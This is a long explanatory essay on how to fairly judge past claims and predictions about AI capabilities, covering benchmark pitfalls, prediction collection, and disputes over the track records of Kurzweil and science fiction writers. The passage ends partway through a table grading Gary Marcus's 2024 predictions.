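# Judging past claims about what AI could do, and keeping track of public predictions

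## What kinds of statement are judged, and what a fair judgment needs

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can or cannot do, at a stated date or at any date. Examples are "computers cannot translate poetry" and "this program reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does". People have made such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, some believing success was close and others that it would never come. In 2012, the researchers Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction, among experts and non-experts alike, was that it was 15 to 25 years away.

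Forecasters use the word "resolution" for deciding that a prediction came true, did not come true or cannot be decided, using a rule and a source that the judge has stated. People who look back at an old claim and announce that its author was right or foolish have seldom resolved it in this sense.

Most current disputes are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure these models, points out that they also do mathematics and write code by predicting the next token.

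A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key, where the score is the share of right answers. People on every side of the argument cite benchmark scores, which can mislead in either direction. *Line Goes Up?* argues that high scores overstate what the models can do, because questions designed to trip them up still expose weak language and reasoning skills. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the opposite error. Some test sets consist only of questions that one particular model got wrong, so that model's score of zero is guaranteed and doesn't measure its ability. Someone could build a set on which a careful person scores zero too, since careful people sometimes disagree with the answer key.

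### Four kinds of statement

Disputes about past claims usually involve one of these, each with an invented example:

- a performance report, which describes how a system did at some date: "The chatbot always gets train times wrong."
- a prediction with a deadline: "By the end of 2027 a chatbot will complete an ordinary tax return that an accountant would sign."
- an impossibility claim: "No chatbot will ever write a joke that makes a stranger laugh."
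- a dead-end claim, which holds that an approach could never reach a given goal, however much anyone developed it: "Language models will never lead to a machine scientist, and more data and computing power won't change that."

Ordinary speech doesn't clearly separate the four kinds of statement. "AI can't do maths" may be a performance report when somebody says it about a wrong answer in March, and become an impossibility claim when somebody else quotes it in December. The judge has to decide which kind it was before looking at the outcome, because different evidence counts for and against each.

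**Performance reports.** The evidence for a performance report is a record of what that system did at that time, so a newer model's success has no bearing on it. Someone who says a system "always" gets train times wrong usually means that it is wrong too often to be useful. Judging that claim requires an error rate and a threshold above which the tool stops being useful for the purpose at hand. The literal claim is different, and a single correct train time would make it false.

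Suppose the chatbot gets 30 train times in 100 wrong. A traveller with no other way to check may reasonably set the threshold at 5%, which makes the complaint fair even though the chatbot is right most of the time. Someone who wants a first guess before looking at the timetable could accept 30%. Estimating the rate also takes enough attempts. If a user sees 20 failures in 20 independent attempts, a true success rate of up to about 14% is still consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05), so the result supports at best the claim that the chatbot "nearly always" fails.

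Charitable reading needs a limit, though. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Luu graded statements by Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry. Zitron said in December 2024 that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu grants that people say "no change" when they mean "little change", so the statements need not add up to zero change over the whole period. But he argues that even this loose reading implies minimal improvement over almost three years, which he considers plainly false. It seems right that a judge may read a word loosely, but must then keep the same loose reading for all of a speaker's statements, and it must still be one that the facts could contradict.

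Loose wording also hurts the speaker. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI tools, posted a warning on his blog that saying "AI is useless" destroys a critic's credibility with everyone whose own use of the tools disproves it. A critic who states an error rate instead avoids this risk.

A claim that is true of every model tested may not hold for later models. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers argued with chatbots about claims the models had at first rejected in the strongest terms. Every model in the first round eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment. A few months later, the researchers repeated the test on successor models, and some of them held firm on key commitments. "Every model gives way" remains correct as a report on the first batch, but as a general claim about language models it would have been proved wrong within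 the year.

**Predictions with a deadline** are the easiest to judge, because the date for checking them is set in advance. In *predictions scorecard*, the roboticist Brooks labels each of his predictions BY a year, NET (no earlier than) a year, or NIML (not in my lifetime). He then colours them by a stated rule, with green for accurate, one colour for too pessimistic and another for too optimistic. A prediction that something will happen by 2027 can come true early but can't fail until 2027 is over, whereas a prediction that it will happen no earlier than 2027 can fail early but can't be confirmed until 2027. A tally taken partway through the period will therefore make forecasters look better or worse depending on which form they used.

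**Impossibility claims.** A single demonstration refutes a claim that AI cannot or will never do something, but no number of failures proves it, since the next attempt might succeed. Luu declined to score a prediction that progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the full range of human abilities) will never happen, partly because nobody could ever mark it as having come true. A prediction that machines will do something "one day" has the opposite problem, because a success would confirm it but no failure can refute it. A scorer who drops one of these kinds of claim from the record as undecidable has to drop the other too.

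The demonstration has to match the claim. One good joke in a thousand attempts refutes "no chatbot will ever write a good joke", but not "chatbots can't write jokes reliably". If the speaker meant the second claim, the judge again needs an error rate and a threshold.

Some impossibility claims could not be refuted by any demonstration. Bowman discusses a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. He accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between words and a world outside language. But on that definition even an excellent translation program works without meaning, so the argument can't be used to predict how well such a program translates. Later authors nonetheless cited it as though it had shown how poorly particular models perform. A statement that AI "cannot" do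 something may be a good definition, but it isn't a capability claim unless its author would have accepted some observation as a refutation.

A **dead-end claim** says that an approach will never reach some goal, so it is false if the approach gets there. If the approach hasn't got there yet, its defenders can always ask for five more years, and there is no date at which that request becomes unreasonable. The approach also changes. Today's chatbots can search the web and run code, and their makers train them further after the initial training on text. When such a system does what a critic said language models never would, the critic can reply, perhaps rightly, that it no longer uses the approach he was talking about. Evidence for a dead-end claim is mostly indirect, such as a proven limit or progress that stalls despite heavy investment.

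### Why a claim about AI ages within months

A statement about "AI" has an unstable subject because, as Bender (2026) observes, the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. Even a product's name covers several things. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the numbers inside a trained model (its weights) are fixed, while the product around the model may add separate storage. A company can also replace the model or give it new tools without changing the product's name.

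These changes come fast. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, counted five changes in which model was considered best in November 2025 alone, with the title moving between three companies, but admits that these judgments rested mostly on impressions. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted by the blogger barnoldlaw (2026) in *AI Safety*, AI agents could reliably do coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, according to the same report, so accurate reports of success and failure can have the same date. A claim can also become false without a dramatic event. Willison (2026) described two models of late 2025 as only incrementally better than earlier ones, yet good enough to open up many much harder coding problems.

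Research papers have this problem too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a medical study and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026, while developers replaced model families every six to nine months. Randomised trials, the most rigorous design, were the worst at identifying the model tested, and half of those that named a model did not specify the version.

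In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from medicine, law, coding and other fields, and traced how a test of one model becomes "AI can't do this". In their made-up but typical example, researchers test a small, cheap model without tools or step-by-step reasoning. The paper's summary says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and the test settings are left out along the way. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the summaries draw a conclusion about AI as a class. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could process give the date of the test. Among 3,868 papers from 2026, they count 185 whose best model was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, or something older. Only 33 of those name the model. Most of the rest say just "ChatGPT", which the count treats as GPT-3.5, so the true figure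 may be lower.

The papers' conclusions may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, and a newer model might fail them too. They also found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested model lagged behind the best one available.

The harness, which is the software around a model in a test (tools, memory, retries), can also change the score. Gringras and Salahshoor start from a published score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools, to reach an estimated 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are interpolations and several also switch to an older model, so the final figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Still, a report that says only "AI scored 10%" could describe the most downgraded setup while its readers picture the original one.

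### What a fair judgment needs

The judge needs the statement's exact words, because "always", "reliably" and "never" determine which kind of statement it is, and a paraphrase tends to lose them. The judge also needs to know when the person made the statement and which version of which system they were using.

Judges must choose the rule for grading a claim before they see the results. For the claim "chatbots can't book a flight", one rule would count the claim as wrong after a single booking, even a lucky one, and another would require 99 successful bookings in 100. Either rule is defensible, but someone who has already seen the results can pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

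A fair judge also asks what evidence was available when the person made the claim, because hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was.

A fair judge treats sceptics and optimists the same way. If "it always fails" may mean "it fails too often", then "it can do your taxes now" may mean "it often gets them right", and the judge asks both speakers for a rate and a threshold. Luu reports that Zitron's defenders often answer criticism by pointing to AI enthusiasts who were wrong. Luu had already reviewed well-known futurists and found them generally wrong too, and he replies that their errors don't make Zitron's any smaller. The same holds when enthusiasts point to sceptics who were wrong.

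The first step is to collect the statements, and the second is to decide whether each came true and what its author could have known at the time. Only then does it make sense to ask whether a failed prediction came from a wrong estimate of capability or a wrong understanding of how the technology works, and to consider the harder case of the dead-end claim. Scoring comes next, first as a method and then in a trial on one sceptic and two optimists. One can then use the method to read the dated records of AI forecasts up to late 2026 and set up a record that other people can check. By then it should be clearer which statements nobody can judge fairly.

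## Collecting the statements

In *futurist predictions*, Luu explains how people with poor records become known for their foresight. He gives the example of a futurist who has made 500 predictions, of which 20 came true. The futurist talks about the 20, and almost nobody checks the other 480. A critic could also publish a list of 20 failures. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show that the futurist was right 4% of the time, because calculating that rate requires the denominator, the total number of predictions the person made.

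### Choosing the set

The most complete set contains every prediction in a body of work, such as all of a columnist's articles from 2020 to 2025. The collector reads everything and writes down each statement about the future, including the dull ones.

A random sample takes less time. If nobody has listed the predictions, the collector can number the articles, draw some with a random number generator and read those in full. If 40 out of 100 randomly drawn predictions were right, the share of all the predictions that were right is probably within about 10 percentage points of 40%. The margin is wider if the collector drew articles rather than individual predictions, because predictions in the same article tend to resemble each other. Nobody can calculate such a margin for a sample put together from memory, however large it is.

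Using a list that someone else made stops the grader from picking people he expects to fail. Luu took his predictors from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six people and gave reasons, such as that the physicist Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future to grade. All the futurists he graded had poor records. For contrast, he added people he remembered as accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, and he warns that this may have introduced biases. Their better results don't show that insiders predict better than futurists, because Luu chose them for having been right. Yegge is a partial exception, because Luu says Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him.

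Speakers also choose what to predict. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets. According to Luu, he did this mostly by taking the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered. Even if the list is complete, it is weak evidence of whether Caplan would foresee a big change.

People often cite lists of famous failed predictions in arguments about AI. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Each is a falsifiable claim by a notable person, with a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026 and a later assessment that Keenable could cite. The list doesn't show how often anyone was wrong, because it doesn't count all the predictions each person made. Elon Musk appears six times, which would be an error rate of 100% if he made only six such predictions, but 10% if he made 60 and the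 rest came true. The list also includes the chess master David Levy for later extensions of a bet, although he won the original.

Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. The list includes only missed deadlines, so it leaves out sceptics' claims that machines will never do something, which have no deadline. The count therefore doesn't show that optimists are wrong about 20 times as often as sceptics.

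### The Arb Research study

In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the study. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were and chose them. He checked briefly that they had made relevant predictions, and says he didn't try other groups and discard them. The accuracy of their predictions may still have influenced the choice somewhat, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly is perhaps less likely to be remembered as one of the greats.

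Arb gathered digital copies of the writers' books, essays and interviews, 475 files in all, covering about a third of their non-fiction. It was the third that Arb could get, so it wasn't a random sample. Arb left out the fiction, because it wanted to grade what the writers themselves expected. It then looked for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand, and dropped any that had no bearing on technology. With the help of contractors, it recorded four things about each remaining prediction:

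- how many years ahead it looked (most had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average for the same author's dated predictions)
- whether it was right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss"
- whether it concerned what technology could do, its interaction with the economy, or its interaction with culture
- how difficult it was, on a scale from 1 to 5

On the difficulty scale, a prediction scored 1 if people already generally knew it, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above the trend or unusually detailed, and 5 if it was prescient, with no trend to go by. The scorers had to guess how each prediction would have sounded decades earlier.

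The project took about eight weeks. Arb published its data, offered $5 for every cell it changed after a reader's objection, and logged the objections. One reader noticed that Arb had marked Heinlein right for forecasting that one electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb agreed that this was a mistake and said it would change the grade to ambiguous.

Karnofsky calculated hit rates for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He divided the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses.

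| Predictions counted | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5, technology only, definite date | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Filtering the predictions raises Asimov's rate from 44% (23 right, 29 wrong) to 83% (5 right, 1 wrong) without changing any grades. Much of the rise comes from removing his 37 predictions about the economy and culture, of which only 12 were right. His one wrong prediction in the strictest row is the 1964 forecast that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. The same filters raise Clarke's rate much less, and counting only difficult predictions reduces Heinlein's score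 to almost zero.

Karnofsky had reason to care most about the technology row, since he wanted to learn how far to trust forecasts of what AI will be able to do. But the filter, like the grading rule, should be settled before the judge sees the results. The strictest row also has only six predictions. Five were right, which is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 44% to 97% (a 95% interval), so it is weak evidence that Asimov did better on these predictions than on the rest.

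A prediction can also move between rows when its difficulty score changes. Clarke forecast in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth. This counted as a difficult prediction when Karnofsky drafted his article, but Arb later lowered its difficulty score to 3. Karnofsky disagrees with the lower score.

Luu argues that near misses should count as misses, not be left out. Asimov has 14 predictions in the combined "ambiguous or near miss" group. If all 14 were misses, his overall rate would be 23 out of 66, or 35%, so under Luu's rule it lies between 35% and 44%. Luu's rule seems better for predictions that name a date or a quantity, since otherwise being slightly wrong doesn't lower a forecaster's rate.

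### Predictions that rise and fall together

Someone who believes that computer chips will keep improving at the same pace can predict faster laptops, faster phones and faster supercomputers. If the belief is wrong, all three predictions are likely to fail together, so recording all three provides little more evidence than recording one.

Statisticians can estimate how much evidence a set of correlated predictions provides. If *n* predictions are all equally likely to come true, and each pair has correlation *ρ*, their hit rate is about as reliable as one from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent predictions. With 40 predictions and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is 40 / 8.8, or between four and five. Nobody can measure *ρ* precisely for a columnist's forecasts, but a long list of them doesn't guarantee much evidence.

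The problem also affects comparisons between people. According to Luu, many of the futurists he reviewed took Moore's law, an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, to mean that everything good about computers doubles every 18 months. Their forecasts failed together when that turned out to be false.

A collector can group predictions by the belief behind them and report the number of groups next to the number of statements. Four of Musk's six entries on Keenable's list are about self-driving cars and two are about AI smarter than people, so the six may reflect only two beliefs. Each deadline was still a separate public commitment, so counting all six is fair for measuring how often Musk misses deadlines, but it exaggerates the number of subjects he was wrong about.

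Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can also change the score. The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. His graders counted this as two predictions. One grader marked the forecast false and the addition true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on a failed forecast.

### Lost conditions and changed pages

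Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this prediction wrong, even though the first satellite went up eight years later. It took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people, because in the preceding lines a couple discuss the pleasures of living on the Moon for a frail old aunt. A collector who had saved only the quoted sentence would have missed this context.

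Conditions and doubts get lost in the same way. Keenable acknowledges that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, explicitly gave his forecast as a set of probabilities, and that its list grades only the early dates he considered plausible. The list also includes a statement in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "might". Copying these entries without the caveats makes possibilities look like firm predictions. The collector should therefore copy any "if", "might" or percentage along with the prediction, and enough of the surrounding text to show what the speaker was talking about.

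Authors also change their texts. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Luu notes that Ehrlich later changed the period to "1970s and 1980s". A collector with only the later edition would record the wrong deadline.

Archives such as archive.org keep dated copies of web pages. Luu used an archive to check a claim about Kurzweil's accuracy that was based on a Wikipedia list, retrieving the list as it stood when the claim was published. An archived copy proves that the words were on the page by the date of the copy, though they may have been there earlier. Archives also miss many pages, so a missing copy doesn't prove that someone never made a statement.

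Deletions can bias a record in either direction. A forecaster looks better than he should if he removes his failed predictions, and worse if his critics save screenshots only of his worst posts. If a statement is known to have existed but can't be found, it is better to list it as missing than to leave it out.

### Collecting at the time or afterwards

In *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Taylor grades 12 forecasts about 2025 and records dozens more about 2026 to 2050. She marks one of the 12 correct and one partly correct, and concludes that they mostly overestimated AI's progress. However, she calls her selection a convenience sample, meaning that she took what was easy to find, and adds that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Only two of the 12 predicted that AI would fall short, which is too few to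 compare sceptics with optimists. The one by the critic Gary Marcus was correct, and Taylor's own was false.

The forecasts that were still open are more valuable because nobody could choose them by their outcome. They include David Patterson's claim that there was "zero chance" of not having AI capable of all jobs by the end of 2026, and Daniel Jeffries's claim that AI would not be doing any job a human can do within a year or two. If a later grader quotes only one of them, readers can find the other in the same post. But six of the 12 forecasts Taylor graded for 2025 were both made and graded within the year that the post covers, so she may have selected some of them when the result was already clear.

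Statements can still be collected fairly after their outcomes are known if the rule for including them ignores how they turned out. Arb worked decades after the predictions and collected both failures and successes, whereas Keenable's rule admits only failures. But even under a fair rule, knowing the outcome can affect what a collector recognises as a prediction. Luu found that Arb had scored as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asked whether computers would spoil professional sports, and another about what "may well" happen, though neither could have turned out wrong. A collector may notice such a passage because events later resembled it and skip an equally vague one about something that never happened, which would add successes to the record without the matching failures.

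Round-ups made at the time have the opposite weakness, since their compilers tend to record whatever people are arguing about that year. They are still the better source for disputes about who was right, because the compiler doesn't yet know which statements will turn out to be wrong.

### Lists extracted by a language model

A reader of Taylor's post suggested using software to gather every casual prediction by about 100 prominent AI commentators. That would provide a denominator with little effort, if the software found the predictions reliably.

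In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to find the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. OpenAI's later model o1 found from 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, o1 recovered 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. The four it missed included a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer suspects the model had merged with other predictions about space. Merging changes the hit rate even when every grade is right, because it reduces the total number of predictions.

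Both models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compares eight models with human readers at finding the claims companies make when they first sell shares to the public. Gemma 4 31B, the best overall, found 58% to 92% of the claims the human readers had marked, depending on the group of claims. The weakest model found fewer than 20% in every group. The models also left out parts of claims and merged separate ones. The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

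Models also add things that are not in the source. For *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), reviewers checked what a model had extracted from 20 news articles. They found at least one unsupported detail for 17 of the articles and omissions for 8. The model got the time of the event wrong in 23 of the 65 statements where the reviewers could check it. In a list of predictions, an error like that could make a prediction that came true on time look as if it had missed its deadline.

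Checking only the statements a model has found doesn't show which ones it missed. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), two people checked 303 items that a model had flagged in news coverage of betting markets. According to the first checker's labels, about 99% of the sentences the model had identified as citing betting odds did cite them. The researchers note that this figure doesn't measure how many such sentences the model missed, and they tested part of that separately on a small set built by hand.

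Someone who uses a model to collect predictions can ask it for exact quotations and search the original text for each one, which exposes invented wording. A person should also read a random selection of the documents in full, without seeing the model's list, and then count the predictions the model missed. If the model missed a larger share of the failed predictions than of the successful ones, the hit rate will be too high even when every quotation is genuine.

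## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Graders can disagree widely about the same forecaster. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Estimates of how often he was right range from 7% to 86%, because the graders used different lists and applied different rules.

### Ray Kurzweil's record

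The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86%. He had a commercial interest in the answer, because, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out, his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. One was a school that charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. But his complaint about his critics is fair, since one of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counted as right.

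The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade 172 statements from the book's forecasts for 2009 (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). They could mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. In the first group, of nine people, 42% of the marks were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, was harsher, with 30% and 57%.

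Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The predictions did much worse this time. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 52% were judged false, 15% weakly false, 10% undecided, 12% weakly true and 12% true.

The 7% comes from Luu, who graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it in an article repeating the 86%. The list's target dates run from 1985 to 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 if some arguable ones count. The list therefore doesn't support Diamandis's claim, but Luu didn't regrade the 147 predictions from which Kurzweil had calculated the 86%.

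| Grader | List | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | His 1999 book, for 2009 | 147 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's first group | The same book, for 2009 | 172 | 42% of marks true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | The same book, for 2009 | 172 | 30% of marks true or weakly true |
| Volunteers for 2019 | The same book, for 2019 | 105 | 24% of marks true or weakly true |
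| Luu | Wikipedia's list, for 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% correct |

The three rows about 2009 come closest to a like-for-like comparison, although the graders divided the text into predictions differently. Kurzweil himself has counted both 108 and 147 predictions in it.

### Three predictions, graded twice

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", meaning chips with circuits stacked in layers. He counts it as right because most chips then made for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices had such layers. He concedes that layered circuits were not yet common in all chips, and cites a forecast that one newer type would reach 6% of the market by 2015. The prediction is true under a lenient rule that requires three-dimensional chips to be common in at least one kind of product, but on Kurzweil's own evidence it looks false under a strict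 rule that requires them to be common among chips in general.

Another forecast for 2009 was that people would use personal computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu marks it false because the "and" means all four sizes had to arrive, and only the book-sized ones had. Kurzweil counts a similar prediction, that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", as true because people carried music players in their shirt pockets and wore small ones as pins. A lenient grader might reason the same way about the forecast Luu rejects, or might award it a quarter of a point.

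Kurzweil and Luu disagree about whether the prediction of a telephone that translates speech came true. Kurzweil says critics were wrong to call it a miss, because he had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008 and translation apps were among the most popular on several makes of phone by December 2009. Luu counts it as a miss. He was grading a version of the prediction that Wikipedia dated to the early 2000s, and he considered the technology basically hopeless even in 2010. The lenient rule requires only that people could buy such a product, while the strict one requires that two people could hold a conversation with it.

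### What the rule has to settle

The two graders hardly dispute the facts in these examples. Their verdicts differ because of choices that no one had made in advance.

Predictions with several parts are the largest source of disagreement. If a prediction has four independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all four do is 41%. A grader who requires every detail to be right will therefore fail many forecasters who were mostly right. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions himself and found five true to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten, and required every part to be basically right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%.

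It seems best to count a prediction whose parts are joined by "and" as true overall only if every part came true, and to publish the marks for the parts beside that verdict. The grader should split the text into parts before checking any outcomes. Otherwise, if three statements depend on a fourth, a forecaster who splits them afterwards can count four successes if the fourth came true, but only one failure if it didn't.

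A prediction may also include a reason. The futurist Patrick Dixon wrote that software would always have bugs because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new machines. Luu agrees about the bugs but rejects the explanation. He gave futurists credit in such cases, though read strictly, a prediction with a false reason is false. A grader can mark the outcome and record the reason separately.

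Graders need to limit how late a prediction can come true, because many forecasts about technology will come true eventually. Kurzweil argues that his predictions were for decades, not specific years, so one that was still a few years from coming true could be "essentially correct". When Armstrong graded ten of these predictions, he accepted anything that had happened by the end of 2011. One reader objected that when everybody expects a development, only predicting its timing is impressive.

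The instructions to volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* based the allowance for timing on each prediction's wording. A forecast of a pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. The volunteers also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Otherwise, Kurzweil could have been credited for predicting that most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the virus.

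A simple rule is to allow one year of error for every ten years of forecast and to put anything that comes true later than that in a separate "late" column. A sceptic who said "not before 2030" about something should get the same allowance if it happens slightly earlier.

**"Most people"** could mean most people on Earth or most people the author knows. One prediction was that most people would own more than one personal computer by 2019. Luu marked it false, while granting that it was probably true of the wealthiest tenth of Americans. Armstrong assumed that Kurzweil meant technologically advanced countries and, when in doubt, the United States. Either reading can be reasonable for a given book, but a grader who switches between them can reach almost any result.

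**Vague words** can also lead graders to disagree. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 cables would be "disappearing". Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, marked this weakly true because wireless devices had become more common. Luu marked it false and added that cables hadn't come close to disappearing by 2022. Armstrong took the word to mean "becoming rarer", while Luu took it to mean "nearly gone". Graders can avoid some of these disagreements by setting numerical thresholds before they start, such as at least a fifth of households for "common" and at least nine tenths for "ubiquitous".

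Armstrong thought forecasters should be held responsible for ambiguity in their predictions, since they could have written more clearly. That is a sensible default, but it biases the result. A detailed statement about the future can be false in more ways than it can be true, so misreadings will on average count against the forecaster.

Graders should be able to mark a prediction "undecidable" if it is worded so that no evidence could settle it, or if nobody can obtain the evidence, but not because they lack interest in checking. Armstrong's volunteers used that verdict for slightly more than a tenth of their marks. Luu left three of Kurzweil's predictions as "unknown" and explained that he didn't care to look them up because so few of the others were right. Those three couldn't have brought the total anywhere near 86%, but skipping predictions for this reason lets a grader's early impression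 of a forecaster determine the later marks.

The report should show how much the undecided predictions could change the hit rate. If 40 predictions out of 100 are right, 50 are wrong and 10 are undecidable, the hit rate is 44% if the undecidable ones are excluded and somewhere from 40% to 50% if they are included.

### Was the futurists' record "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, called the record of past futurists "fine". He rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", with predictions that were too aggressive but included some notable hits. He argued that if people who predicted casually had done tolerably well, forecasters who weigh evidence and state probabilities should do better.

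Luu objects that Karnofsky rounds up at every step. For Kurzweil's predictions, Karnofsky counted "weakly true" marks with the "true" ones and "weakly false" with "false", whereas Luu holds that anything less than "true" is false as written. The 12% for 2019 is the share of "true" marks among all those that 34 people gave, but Karnofsky, like Slashdot, took it to be the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". He adds that most of the predictions Kurzweil got right on Wikipedia's list were dull, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse.

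Luu is right about what the 12% measures, but his average is a strict test. If 29 of the 34 volunteers call a prediction true and the other five call it false, its average is about 1.6 and it doesn't count as true. A reader who recalculated the results found 3 true predictions (3%) by Luu's rule, 6 if the median mark had to be "true", and 14 (13%) if "true" only had to be the most frequent mark. Nobody had announced beforehand which rule would apply. Luu also worried about volunteers who had skipped statements. This matters little for 2019, since the volunteers gave 3,078 of 3,570 possible marks, and leaving out the nine who skipped the most didn't change any of the three counts.

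The same reader rejected the idea that a prediction is simply false if it isn't entirely true. Someone who in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 was wrong if it happened in 2011, but far less wrong than someone who predicted one for 1965 that still hasn't happened.

Another reader was at first annoyed that Luu faults futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade predictions that something "may" happen. The reader later decided that the two points were mostly unrelated. That seems right, since graders can't check a claim that something "may" happen, but a forecaster can express doubt as a probability, which graders can check over many predictions.

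People also argued about whether modern forecasts are better, a dispute that grading old predictions can't settle. Luu's main example is a model of when AI will transform society, on which Karnofsky had relied. Luu wrote that the model's estimate could range from 34% to 88%, depending largely on how much cheaper computing becomes, and that the person who estimated this was not an expert on computer chips. A defender of the model, who disclosed that he was married to its author, replied that it would take a ten-million-fold change in that quantity to move the result from 34% to 78%.

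Karnofsky and Luu agree about most of what happened with the old predictions. Nobody can check a verdict of "fine" until the person giving it says what they are comparing the predictions with. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, but there is no obvious way to calculate what chance would give for predictions this varied.

### The inversion test

Someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a sense in which a vague prediction fits it. The inversion test makes this harder. The grader writes down the negation of the prediction and asks which of the two describes the outcome better.

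Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, applied the test to seven predictions Gary Marcus made for 2024. Marcus had claimed that all seven came true and asked Habryka for a critique.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023 | 0.35 | More than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Models that reason at length before answering were a massive advance |
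| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
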